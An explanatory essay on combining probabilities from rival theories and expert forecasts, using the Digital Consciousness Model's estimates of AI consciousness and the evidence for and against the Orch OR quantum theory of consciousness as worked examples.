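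By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that the amount of deference should depend on whether a system rewards people for being right. An investor who spots an obviously underpriced share can make money by buying it, so such errors rarely last. Central bank officials, however, may gain nothing by correcting a mistake. Yudkowsky had sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight, and he considered himself vindicated when the bank changed course in 2013 and the economy improved. He adds that people who defer to experts still have to use their own judgement to decide who the experts are.

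But almost anyone can use this argument. People with bad theories also have explanations of why the establishment ignores them, and a few remembered successes are no better evidence than the story of Wegener. Yudkowsky's test is more useful when an analyst applies it to one claim at a time. A laboratory that demonstrated lasting quantum states in microtubules, and showed that consciousness depended on them, would become famous, so biologists have good reason to look for such states and their doubts deserve considerable deference. Few people have a comparable incentive to work out how Orch OR would change the moral risks of AI. There may be no expert majority to defer to on that question, and the analyst's own reasoning may be as good a guide as any, provided others can check it.

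Discontinuous takeoff is harder to ask experts about, because the people with the best information work at companies that gain from excitement about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would not defer to the AI safety community either, since they regard its typical view as highly contested and rather alarmist. The superforecasters in the tournament are not a clear alternative, given their record on AI progress. An analyst can still ask people in all of these groups how likely they think the theory is, how large the risk would be if it were true, and why. The analyst can then keep each group's answers separate until there is a defensible way to combine them.

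## Combining rival theories into one estimate

The right way to combine several probabilities depends on whether they come from rival theories or from people who disagree. Suppose an analyst has ten estimates of the chance of some harm, nine of 1% and one of 50%. Three common methods of combining them give very different answers.

| Method | What the analyst calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities | 5.9% |
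| Logarithmic pool | Weighted geometric average of the odds, turned back into a probability | About 1.6% |
| Median | Middle estimate | 1% |

For the logarithmic pool, the analyst first turns each probability into odds, which are 1 to 99 for an estimate of 1% and 1 to 1 for an estimate of 50%. With equal weights, the average is:

(1/99)^0.9 × (1/1)^0.1 ≈ 0.016

Odds of 0.016 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 1.6%.

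### Theories that exclude one another

If the ten estimates come from ten equally likely theories, exactly one of which is true, the correct combined estimate is 5.9%. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, each theory would be true in 100. The harm would happen in one world for each of the nine low-risk theories and in 50 for the tenth, or 59 in all. An estimate of 1.6% would account for only 16 of them.

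In general, if each theory has a weight w and a conditional risk r, and the weights add up to 1, then:

P(harm) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The earlier formula for adding one minority theory to a baseline estimate is the same rule with two entries, the theory and its denial.

The rule works only if the theories exclude one another and cover every possibility. Orch OR and non-computable cognition fail the first condition because the full version of Orch OR includes non-computable cognition. An analyst who gives non-computable cognition 2% and Orch OR 0.5% should list three possibilities: Orch OR at 0.5%, non-computable cognition without Orch OR at 1.5%, and neither at 98%. The second condition is harder to meet because the correct theory may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

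### People who disagree

Combining the opinions of ten forecasters is different from combining ten theories. The forecasters may all have read the same papers, several may be partly right, and all ten estimates may be poor. Probability theory alone does not determine how to combine their opinions, so the choice of rule depends on which faults the analyst is most willing to accept.

One high estimate can dominate many low ones in the linear pool, while the logarithmic pool is more sensitive to estimates very close to zero. If the tenth forecaster says one in a million instead of 50%, the linear pool gives 0.9% and the logarithmic pool gives 0.4%. If that forecaster says zero, the logarithmic pool also gives zero, whatever the other nine say.

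Updating on new evidence before or after pooling changes the result of a linear pool but not of a logarithmic one. Suppose one expert gives a harm a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, and they then see evidence with a Bayes factor of 5 in favour of the harm. If the analyst averages the two opinions before updating, the linear pool rises from 25.5% to 63%. If the experts update first, they reach about 5% and 83%, which average 44%. The logarithmic pool gives 33% in either order. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian.

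The logarithmic pool has its own inconsistency: its estimates for separate causes may not add up to a total that the experts agree on. Suppose two experts both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50%. The first attributes 49 percentage points to accidents and 1 to deliberate misuse, while the second does the reverse. Pooling each cause separately, the linear pool gives 25% for each, which adds up to 50%. The logarithmic pool gives about 9% for each, or 18% in total, even though both experts said 50%.

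No formula avoids both problems, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). Mathematicians have also worked out which requirements lead to which rule. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that, with more than two possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that leaves a unanimous opinion unchanged and calculates an event's pooled probability only from the probabilities people gave that event. A theorem in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) shows that the logarithmic pool is the only rule that is externally Bayesian, leaves a unanimous opinion unchanged and meets one further technical condition. Some statisticians think such requirements are too strict, because a pooled probability is nobody's belief and need not behave like one person's.

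With minority theories, it helps to know why the forecasters disagree. If the one who says 50% has the same information as the others and just tends to give high numbers, the logarithmic pool or the median is a sensible way to limit that forecaster's influence. But if that forecaster expects a discontinuous takeoff and the other nine do not, the ten numbers reflect two theories. The analyst should then use the linear pool and weight each theory by its probability, which may differ from its share of the forecasters.

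Surveys of AI risk usually report medians, such as the 2% and 10% that the Forecasting Research Institute published. A median can hide a minority theory completely. If a tenth of respondents raised their estimates from 50% to 99%, the median would stay the same.

The choice of pool also affects the weight a theory gets. Suppose the ten numbers are credences in discontinuous takeoff, the baseline risk is 0.1%, and the risk if the theory is true is 50%. The overall risk is about 3.0% with the weight from the linear pool, 0.9% with the weight from the logarithmic pool, and 0.6% with the median. Whichever weight the analyst chooses, they must still use the linear pool to average the risk across theories.

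### Letting the evidence change the weights

In the example of the two experts, the linear pool gave 63% if the analyst averaged before updating and 44% if the analyst updated first. This inconsistency disappears if the two estimates come from rival theories and the analyst also updates the theories' weights. For example, theories A and B start with equal weights and imply risks of 1% and 50%. The new evidence has a 50% chance of appearing if the harm is coming and a 10% chance if it is not. The evidence therefore had a 10.4% chance of appearing under theory A and a 30% chance under theory B. Since the evidence was more likely under B, B's weight rises from 50% to 74%. Averaging the updated risks of 5% and 83% with the new weights gives 63%, the same as averaging first.

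The method that updates both is Bayesian model averaging. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes it as averaging at two levels, first over the uncertain numbers inside each model and then over the models. The analyst multiplies each theory's old weight by the probability it gave to the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new weight of theory k = (old weight of k × probability of the data under k) / (sum of the same product for every theory)

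The figures below are invented.

| Theory | Old weight | Probability of the data | New weight | Risk if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream theory | 70% | 10% | 51% | 1% |
| Its main rival | 28% | 20% | 41% | 5% |
| Minority theory | 2% | 50% | 7% | 50% |

The overall risk doubles from 3.1% to about 6.3%, although the risk under each theory has not changed.

A vague theory does badly under this method because it spreads its probability over many possible results. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) warns that a model's weight can depend heavily on how wide a range the analyst allows for its unknown quantities. If one of those quantities is close to zero, allowing values up to about 1,000 instead of about 10 would hardly change its estimate but could divide the model's weight by 100. Minority theories often leave important quantities open, so their weight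 may depend on how wide a range their supporters defend.

Bayesian model averaging also assumes that exactly one of the listed models produced the data. If none did, the weights tend to settle too confidently on a single model, according to *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023), and a fresh sample of data may favour a different one. Suppose two models are both false, but one typically makes each observation 10% more probable than the other. After 100 observations, the odds in its favour are nearly 14,000 to 1. It is the better model, but someone who saw only the weights would think it almost certainly true.

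### The Digital Consciousness Model

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) averages over rival theories to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, meaning that they have subjective experience. Some of the model's 13 "stances" are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which associates consciousness with a central store of information that many specialized processes can use. Others are informal views, such as the idea that a system is more likely to be conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person.

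The evidence consists of 206 indicators, such as whether a system is made of carbon compounds and how well it solves visual puzzles. These indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, such as intelligence and self-modelling, and each stance specifies how strongly each feature counts for or against consciousness. Experts estimated the probability that each indicator is present in a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Six experts answered every question and ten answered some. The team then ran its own model hundreds of times, each time randomly marking every indicator as present or absent according to the experts' probabilities.

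Every stance starts with a probability of 1/6 that the system is conscious. For language models from 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the final medians ranged from 0.02 to 0.57, depending on the stance. The highest came from a stance that associates consciousness with cognitive complexity. The two lowest came from a stance based on similarity to living organisms and a stance that associates consciousness with electromagnetic fields.

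To weight the stances, Shiller and colleagues asked 13 experts to rate each one's plausibility from 0 to 10, then divided each stance's average rating by the sum of the averages for all 13 stances. The electromagnetic field stance, which they call speculative, averaged 1.69 and received about 3% of the weight. The top-rated stance averaged 5.92 and received about 11%. The combined median was 0.08 for the language models, 0.49 for chickens, 0.85 for humans and 0.006 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Weighting all the stances equally also produced 0.08 for the language models.

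The evidence lowered the odds that the language models are conscious from 1:5 to 8:92. Shiller and colleagues divide the second odds by the first and report the result, 0.43, as the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor. By this measure, the evidence is a little over twice as probable if the models are not conscious as if they are. The ratio is 4.6 in favour of consciousness for chickens and about 28 for humans.

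Shiller and colleagues do not endorse the 8% figure, because it depends heavily on the starting probability. They chose 1/6 partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see. Applying the same ratio of 0.43 to a starting probability of 50% gives about 30%, and applying it to 1% gives about 0.4%. They are more confident in the direction of the evidence and the ranking of the systems, which both stayed much the same when they tried other starting probabilities.

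#### Fixed weights and a median

The model updates each stance's estimate on the evidence, then averages the estimates without updating the stances' weights. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that this final step is "non-Bayesian". As a result, whether the combined evidence appears to favour consciousness or count against it can depend on the starting probability. Suppose two stances have equal weight, and the evidence has a Bayes factor of 0.1 under one and 7 under the other. The average rises to 30% if the starting probability is 1/6, but falls to 48% if it is 50%. The method allows such reversals, although the team's own combined results did not show one.

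It is unclear what data could update the weights, because nobody can directly check whether a chicken or a chatbot is conscious. Humans are the one case almost everyone accepts. They scored a median of 0.96 under the biological stance but only 0.60 under a stance based purely on recurrent processing, in which information passes repeatedly through the same loops. Treating human consciousness as known would favour the biological stance over the recurrent one by a factor of 1.6. But the team thinks low human scores mostly reflect a shortage of good indicators for some stances, and if so, this update would lower the weight of theories that are hard to measure. When the team used fewer categories for the strength of evidence, the human score under global workspace theory fell from about 0.80 to about 0.4, so an update based on such scores would partly reflect how the team built the model.

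The figure of 0.08 is also a median, which matters because a few stances gave much higher results than the rest. Four of the 13 ended above 1/6, including one at 0.57, and none ended below 0.02. Even if the other three were barely above 1/6 and the remaining nine were all at 0.02, the weighted average of the 13 medians would still be about 0.10. If the stances are rival theories, the linear pool is the appropriate rule, and the evidence against consciousness in language models is weaker than the ratio of 0.43 indicates.

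The 2024 AI models are now far behind the leading systems. According to a note Shiller and colleagues added to their report, The Economist used the same model and indicators for an August 2026 article, with newer data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version. The 0.08 figure therefore comes from the first version of the model and applies to an older generation of AI.

A combined estimate can depend heavily on how the theories are weighted. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sorted theories of consciousness by the level at which they describe a system: its behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its self-maintenance as an organism, or its interaction with its surroundings. Their results for current language models ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they divided credence among the levels and how they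 read the evidence. They stress that these figures illustrate the effect of different assumptions and are not a measured range.

### Adding a quantum stance

Shiller and colleagues list quantum mechanisms among the views they left out and might add later, along with panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, and several others. A quantum stance based on Orch OR would give language models a result near zero, because they run on ordinary chips. If it had a weight of 5% and the other stances shrank in proportion, the combined figure would be:

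0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.076

This is an approximation, because 0.08 is a median and medians do not combine exactly as averages do. A precise answer would require rerunning the model. Still, the change is tiny compared with the effect of choosing a different starting probability.

Which stances lose the 5% can matter more than the quantum stance's own result. If it all came from the biological stance, which gives language models 0.02, the combined figure would be about 0.079. If it all came from the cognitive complexity stance, which gives them 0.57, the figure would fall to about 0.05. An analyst who becomes more convinced of Orch OR therefore has to decide which other views have become less likely.

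Chandaria and colleagues make part of this decision explicit by treating Penrose and Hameroff's theory as an extra condition on theories about a system's internal causal structure, rather than as a separate view. Under this condition, an indicator counts only if the system achieves it through the right quantum process. An analyst using their scheme could divide the credence in these causal theories between a quantum version and an ordinary one. If the causal theories had 20% and the quantum version got a quarter of that, its weight would again be 5%, but none of it would come from theories about computation or behaviour.

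The Digital Consciousness Model's rating scale would make it hard to give a quantum stance a very low weight. The 13 experts all answered in whole numbers. If an expert rated 12 stances at 5 out of 10 and the quantum stance at 1, the quantum stance would get 1.6% of the weight. The expert could choose zero instead, but could not express a credence of one in a thousand. Five of the 13 experts gave zero to the electromagnetic field stance, while two gave it 5. If those ratings had been credences, a single zero would have eliminated the stance in a logarithmic pool.

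A reader of *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)*, a shorter account by the same team, objected more broadly to such weights, arguing that people seldom give a model less than a tenth of an equal share, even when they know too little to justify any weight at all. The reader imagined asking seven-year-olds for the exponent that describes how gravity weakens with distance. The correct answer is −2, but if some children guessed −20 or −200, the average might be −45. Derek Shiller replied that experts on consciousness disagree about fundamentals, and that the team was aiming for a result that people with different views could accept, even if everyone thought the weights were flawed.

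The gravity example exaggerates the danger somewhat, because an exponent can be any size while a probability cannot exceed 1. But the objection is serious when the baseline estimate is small. If one of 13 stances received a tenth of an equal share, its weight would be about 0.8%. A result of 50% from that stance would add 0.4 percentage points to the total, which is a minor change to an estimate of 8% but would quadruple an estimate of 0.13%.

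### Theories nobody has thought of

The weights in the Digital Consciousness Model add up to 1 across its 13 stances, which leaves no weight for the catch-all hypothesis that the truth is some theory nobody has listed. The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason to take that hypothesis seriously. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even when the evidence available at the time supported those theories about as well as the ones they believed. Stanford calls these theories unconceived alternatives and argues that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

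Stanford objects to accepting a theory because it has done better than its rivals. This method works well only if the true theory is among the candidates. Kelvin, for example, would not have found radioactivity by comparing every source of heat known at the time. Laudan's argument instead relies on a count of successful theories that turned out to be false.

Shiller and colleagues considered adding an "Unknown Theory X" but decided against it because they did not know what weight to give it or what it would predict. Not knowing what a theory predicts is a fundamental problem for any Bayesian method. To update on an observation, an analyst needs its probability under each hypothesis, and under a catch-all hypothesis that probability is an average over theories nobody can describe. Shiller and colleagues also thought their more general stances would cover many undiscovered theories. For example,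 if consciousness depends on some unknown biological process, similarity to living organisms may be the best available sign of it.

The general stances are only a partial substitute because they disagree so much. An unknown theory resembling the biological stance would put language models near 0.02, while one resembling the cognitive complexity stance would put them near 0.57. Giving Theory X zero weight is also hard to defend when the experts' favourite stance averaged less than 6 out of 10 for plausibility.

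One way to include rival theories, which the team suggested, is to generate a random theory for each run of the model. In the discussion of their shorter account, they also mentioned a sceptical stance on which every feature is very weak evidence, so the result stays close to the starting probability of 1/6. Giving that stance a weight of 20% would raise the combined figure from 0.08 to about 0.097. This increase is about four times as large as the decrease from the quantum stance, but it depends entirely on the choice of 1/6, which the team does not claim is correct.

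An analyst can report a range instead of guessing what Theory X would predict. If Theory X has a weight of 20%, the other stances contribute 0.8 × 0.08, or 0.064. Theory X contributes between 0 and 0.2, so the total lies between 0.064 and 0.264. The width of the range equals the weight on Theory X, so readers can see how much of the uncertainty comes from theories nobody has described.

A catch-all for unknown theories also limits how much a minority theory gains when evidence counts against the mainstream view. In the first example of updating, an experimental result with a Bayes factor of 5 raised a credence of 2% to about 9%. Suppose the theory in that example was Orch OR, and the analyst gave 88% to the mainstream view and 10% to a catch-all. Suppose also that the result had a 10% chance under the mainstream view and a 50% chance under both Orch OR and the catch-all. Orch OR then rises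 only to about 7%, because most of the credence the mainstream view loses goes to the catch-all, which rises to 34%.

The 50% for the catch-all is a guess, and Shiller and colleagues worried about having to make such guesses. In this example, though, the guess has a limited effect on the final credence in Orch OR, which would be about 5% if the catch-all made the result certain and about 10% if it made the result impossible. The analyst can therefore say roughly how far the experiment should raise the credence in Orch OR without knowing what the unlisted theories predict.

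## Quantum consciousness and the moral status of AI

The weights of 0.5%, 2% and 5% for Orch OR in the examples so far were only illustrative. An analyst can choose a weight more carefully by splitting the theory into its claims, because different experiments and criticisms bear on different claims.

### From superposition to experience

Microtubules are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres across, with walls of a protein called tubulin. According to Orch OR, a tubulin protein can be in a superposition of two slightly different shapes, in which the positions of its atomic nuclei differ by about the width of a nucleus, a few millionths of a nanometre. Huge numbers of tubulins across many neurons would share a single superposition.

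Penrose argues that such a state cannot last. Mass curves spacetime, so two arrangements of mass at once would mean two differently curved spacetimes at once, which Penrose considers unstable. The superposition collapses into one arrangement after a time of about:

t = ħ / E_G

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements. A larger mass in superposition has a larger E_G and collapses sooner.

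Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, describe how the theory's numbers have changed. The original version set t at 25 milliseconds, to match a 40-per-second rhythm in the brain's electrical activity, which requires about 20 billion tubulins. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose allowed t to be as short as a ten-millionth of a second. A fragile quantum state can survive that long much more easily, but the shorter time requires 50,000 times as many tubulins, about one in 10,000 of those in the brain. Collapses would then occur ten million times a second, far faster than any known rhythm of thought. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubules vibrating at slightly different frequencies produce slower beats, as two nearly identical musical notes do.

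In the final step, each collapse is a moment of experience. Penrose places the raw ingredients of experience in the structure of spacetime, and a collapse gives the brain access to them. On this account, anesthetics cause unconsciousness by binding to tubulin and disrupting the shared quantum state.

### Five claims that must all hold

The probabilities below are invented. Each one is conditional on the claims above it being true, so multiplying down a column gives the credence in the whole theory.

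| Claim | Sympathetic analyst | Sceptical analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Microtubules in warm brain tissue have significant quantum effects | 95% | 80% |
| The effects last long enough, over enough tubulins, to reach Penrose's threshold | 60% | 10% |
| Gravity causes the collapse | 50% | 20% |
| The collapses influence neural activity | 70% | 30% |
| The collapses are moments of experience | 50% | 20% |
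| All five | 10% | 0.1% |

The sympathetic analyst thinks every claim is at least as likely as not and still ends up at 10%. This kind of calculation can exaggerate doubt if the analyst forgets that each probability should assume the earlier claims are true. For example, if billions of tubulins do share a lasting quantum state, there is good reason to suspect that organisms have evolved to use it.

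The table also shows how much an experiment could change the sceptic's credence in Orch OR. Proof that microtubules have significant quantum effects would raise it only from 0.10% to 0.12%, because the sceptic already thought such effects likely. Proof that the effects last long enough would raise it tenfold, to about 1%.

### How long a quantum state could last

A superposition is fragile because its surroundings respond differently to each of the states it combines. Even one passing ion can carry away enough information to destroy it, a process that physicists call decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long this would take in a microtubule. Tegmark imagined a kink, a travelling disturbance with about 1,000 units of electric charge, in two places at once along the tube. The nearest ion would destroy the superposition after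 a time of about:

τ = a³√(mkT) / (gNq²s)

In this formula, a is the distance to the ion, m is its mass, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, g is Coulomb's constant, N is the number of charges in the kink, q is the charge of an electron and s is the distance between the kink's two positions. If s is about the width of a microtubule, the formula gives 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so the state would vanish at least a hundred billion times too soon.

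Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that Tegmark had analysed a different theory. He calculated how long a kink could stay in a superposition of two places, whereas Orch OR proposes proteins in a superposition of two shapes. The nuclei in those two shapes are separated by about ten million times less than Tegmark assumed, and a smaller separation makes the superposition last longer. They also replaced the kink's charge with tubulin's weaker electrical influence on its surroundings. Their corrected time is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, the opposite of what experimenters observe.

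The objection about separation is strong, because a calculation about the wrong superposition cannot refute the theory. But the corrected time is still at least 250 times too short for the original 25-millisecond version. To reach that range, Hagan and colleagues had to suppose that gel-like phases of the cell's interior order the surrounding water and shield the microtubules. They also suggested that energy from metabolism could sustain the quantum state, as a power supply sustains a laser. According to a later analysis that Wiest mentions, the brain is too cold for such energy-driven states, but that analysis modelled simple chains of molecules rather than tubes. The shorter times that Hameroff and Penrose allowed in 2014 fit the corrected estimate better.

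Tegmark's second argument doesn't depend on the details of microtubules. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would decohere within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, because around a million ions would be on both sides of its membrane. Any longer-lived quantum system in the brain would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. Orch OR could avoid this problem if microtubules stayed isolated until they collapsed and influenced neurons only afterwards, but its supporters would then have to explain how such isolated microtubules receive information from the senses.

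Both sides made rough estimates, and only measurement can settle the matter. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a 2026 review, finds no empirical support for long-lived coherence in microtubules at body temperature and no demonstration that microtubules perform quantum processing in a living animal.

### Ultraviolet light from microtubules

The best-known recent evidence of quantum effects in microtubules is in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2024). Tryptophan is an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. When many tryptophan molecules share the absorbed energy in one quantum state, they can emit light faster than they would separately, an effect called superradiance. Faster emission leaves less time to lose the energy as heat, so superradiant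 structures should glow more brightly.

Babcock and colleagues tested this with pig brain proteins in a buffer solution at room temperature. Separate tubulin units re-emitted 10.6% of the photons their tryptophan absorbed, and assembled microtubules re-emitted 17.6%, about two thirds more. At a longer wavelength, which other amino acids hardly absorb, the figures were 10.9% and 14.7%, an increase of about a third.

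The measured increase in yield is in the direction the theory of superradiance predicts, but several times too large. In the model, the yield rises from about 13.4% in a small assembly to a little over 14% in a long microtubule. *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy* (2026) gives a final value of 14.2% when the simulated proteins vary in shape as real ones do. Something besides superradiance may therefore contribute to the increase. Microtubules also scatter light, so their measured yields are midpoints between upper and lower limits. Babcock and colleagues did not measure how quickly the light came out, and they acknowledge that this measurement is needed to establish the rate of emission.

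The paper's most dramatic figures come from simulations. In a centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps cells divide, the brightest state would emit light about 3,600 times as fast as a single tryptophan molecule. With random variation comparable to thermal energy at room temperature, the figure falls to about 20 times. *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026) likewise finds that disorder weakens the shared quantum state and confines it to small regions.

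Even a perfect demonstration of superradiance would show only that microtubules have quantum effects in warm conditions. Superradiance involves electrons that have absorbed light, but Orch OR needs whole proteins to be in two shapes at once. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an experiment in which absorbed energy travelled 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule, and 5.6 or 5.8 nanometres when the solution contained an anesthetic. Supporters of Orch OR cite this reduction as a sign that anesthetics interfere with quantum processes. But even without an anesthetic, the energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin unit, which is 8 nanometres, and Orch OR needs a quantum state that extends over billions of these units.

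### Looking for collapse underground

The claim that gravity causes collapse belongs to physics and could be true even if brains make no use of it. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, tested a version that combines Penrose's ideas with those of the physicist Lajos Diósi. In Diósi's mathematics, collapse happens at random and constantly jostles every particle. Charged particles give off radiation when jostled, so ordinary matter should emit very faint radiation.

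The team looked for this glow at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead blocks nearly all cosmic rays. A germanium detector surrounded by copper and lead collected data for about 62 days. It registered 576 events in the relevant energy range, compared with 506 expected from known radioactivity. The team did not consider the difference a convincing sign of collapse.

The predicted amount of radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³, where R₀ is the length scale at which the theory resolves a particle's mass. Penrose's approach sets R₀ equal to the spread of an atomic nucleus's position, which is about 0.005 nanometres in the germanium crystal. With that value, the detector should have registered roughly 140,000 extra events. The data implied that R₀ must be at least 0.054 nanometres. Results from XENONnT, a dark-matter detector, have since raised the minimum to 0.45 nanometres.

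Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) write in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* that news of the experiment ruling out gravity-related collapse was exaggerated. Several of them worked on the original experiment, and Diósi co-authored both papers. They explain that the experiment ruled out Diósi's mathematics combined with Penrose's value of R₀. Penrose has given only a formula for how long a superposition lasts, not an account of how it collapses, and the formula alone predicts no radiation. The experiment therefore did not test the part of Penrose's proposal that Orch OR uses.

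The result should matter more to analysts who had put more credence in the version of gravity-caused collapse that it ruled out. Suppose an analyst gave gravity-caused collapse a 20% chance, half of it for that version. Their credence would fall to about 11%. An analyst who had considered only Penrose's formula would have no reason to change their credence, because his proposal is too incomplete to fail this test. For the same reason, the test couldn't have supported it. A direct test would put a small mirror into a superposition and measure how long the superposition lasts, but nobody can yet isolate a mirror well enough.

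### A microtubule drug and anesthesia

If anesthetics work by disrupting microtubules, a drug that stabilizes microtubules might make animals harder to anesthetize. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this idea in eight male rats. The researchers exposed the rats to the anesthetic isoflurane and timed how long each took to stop righting itself when turned on its back. The people doing the timing did not know when a rat had received the drug. After receiving it, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), a large effect of 1.9 standard deviations. Seven of the eight were slower.

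The main weakness is that every rat had its drug-free sessions first, so the delay might reflect growing tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance added at most 2.5 seconds a day, or 40 seconds over 16 days, which is too little to explain the result. But the estimate's 95% confidence interval was wide, running from a decrease of 10.5 seconds a day to an increase of 14.5, and an increase of only 4.3 would account for the whole 69 seconds. Four other rats, which never received the drug, also took 69 seconds longer after about 70 days of repeated anesthesia. Their tolerance built up more slowly, so they do not show that tolerance explains the main result. A comparison group that received dummy injections on the same schedule would have given a clearer answer.

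Other evidence suggests the effect may be real. Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice broadly replicated it with different drugs. Breast cancer surgery patients who had taken microtubule-stabilizing chemotherapy needed more opioid painkillers than other patients, though they received about the same amount of anesthetic.

Wiest, who runs the laboratory that did the rat study, also argues from older facts about anesthesia. The potency of anesthetic gases closely follows how well they dissolve in olive oil, although the gases are chemically very different. Half a dose of one gas plus half a dose of another works like one full dose, even when the two affect a particular channel in the cell membrane very differently. Wiest thinks these facts suggest a single main target, and computer models of anesthetics binding to tubulin reproduce the pattern. But Wiest accepts that other targets contribute,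 since mice without working receptors for the brain chemical GABA are somewhat resistant to isoflurane.

Explaining the delay in the rats does not require quantum mechanics. Microtubules carry materials around inside neurons, and Khan and colleagues accept that an anesthetic might weaken the signals between cells by impairing this transport, though they note that nobody has found evidence that isoflurane does so through microtubules. If the delay was 60% likely to appear if Orch OR is true and 40% likely if it is false, because of tolerance or some ordinary effect of the drug, the Bayes factor is 1.5, which raises a 1% credence in Orch OR to about 1.5%.

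### From collapse to experience

Even if gravity did collapse quantum states in microtubules, and the collapses did influence neurons, it would still be an open question whether they had anything to do with experience. Ma and Wang judge quantum theories by whether the physics is feasible, whether the theory explains experience and whether anyone can test it. They rate Orch OR fairly well on testability and consider its feasibility in a living brain uncertain. On explanation, they find that it lacks a rule connecting particular collapses to particular experiences. The theory doesn't specify, for example, which collapses would be the experience of seeing red.

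Most theories of consciousness have the same gap, so it does not count heavily against Orch OR in particular. Wiest argues that a quantum theory has an advantage in explaining why a person sees, hears and thinks as one subject, although the activity behind this is scattered over billions of cells. An entangled quantum state is a single physical thing in a way that separate neurons are not, so a unified experience would correspond to something physically unified. Ma and Wang agree that recent work of this kind strengthens the theory, but say it relies on substantial metaphysical assumptions.

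Wiest also cites brain scans that seemed to detect entanglement in awake volunteers. Ma and Wang found no independent replication, and a critic has proposed that blood flow and the pulsing of the brain with each heartbeat could produce the signal. Ma and Wang's review, however, misreports Hagan and colleagues' recalculation of the decoherence time. It gives the result as 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, a thousand times shorter than Tegmark's estimate, when the actual result was 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

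### What consciousness researchers think

The 166 researchers surveyed by Francken and colleagues rated ten theories and could call as many of them promising as they liked.

| Theory | Central idea | Called promising by |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive processing | The brain constantly predicts its own sensory input | 61.3% |
| Global workspace | Information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain | 58.0% |
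| Higher-order theories | A mental state is conscious when the brain represents itself as having it | 53.8% |
| Integrated information | Consciousness depends on how unified a system's causal structure is | 44.9% |
| Local recurrency | Feedback loops in sensory areas produce experience | 39.2% |
| Sensorimotor theory | Experience is a skill of exploring the world through movement | 33.6% |
| Multiple drafts | The brain runs many parallel versions of events, with no final one | 16.8% |
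| Attended intermediate-level representation | Attention makes mid-level sensory processing conscious | 15.0% |
| Microconsciousness | Separate brain areas each produce a small part of experience | 14.4% |
| Quantum theories | Experience depends on quantum processes | 14.3% |

Quantum theories came last and had the worst average score. The question covered quantum theories in general, so support for Orch OR itself may have been lower. Most respondents worked in neuroscience, psychology or philosophy, and about 39% were graduate students, so their answers are a poor guide to the claims about gravity and decoherence. They also answered before the light and rat experiments.

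Of the respondents, 67.1% thought that machines have or could have consciousness, which contradicts what Orch OR implies about ordinary computers. Yet 67.5% thought that a full explanation of the brain's functions and behaviour would leave something about consciousness unexplained, so their low opinion of quantum theories did not come from a belief that the usual approaches had solved the problem.

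### What the theory would change

Orch OR would reduce the risk of wronging AI systems, since ordinary chips have no orchestrated collapse, but only if collapse is the only way to produce experience rather than just the way brains do it. Even then, the chance that a future AI system can suffer falls only in proportion to the credence in Orch OR. A 1% credence, for example, would lower that chance from 20% to 19.8%.

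The opposite risk is that people will treat unconscious systems as conscious. They might spend heavily to protect software that has no welfare, or hesitate to shut down a dangerous system for fear of harming it. Orch OR makes it more likely that treating AI systems as conscious is a mistake, but again only slightly for anyone who doubts the theory.

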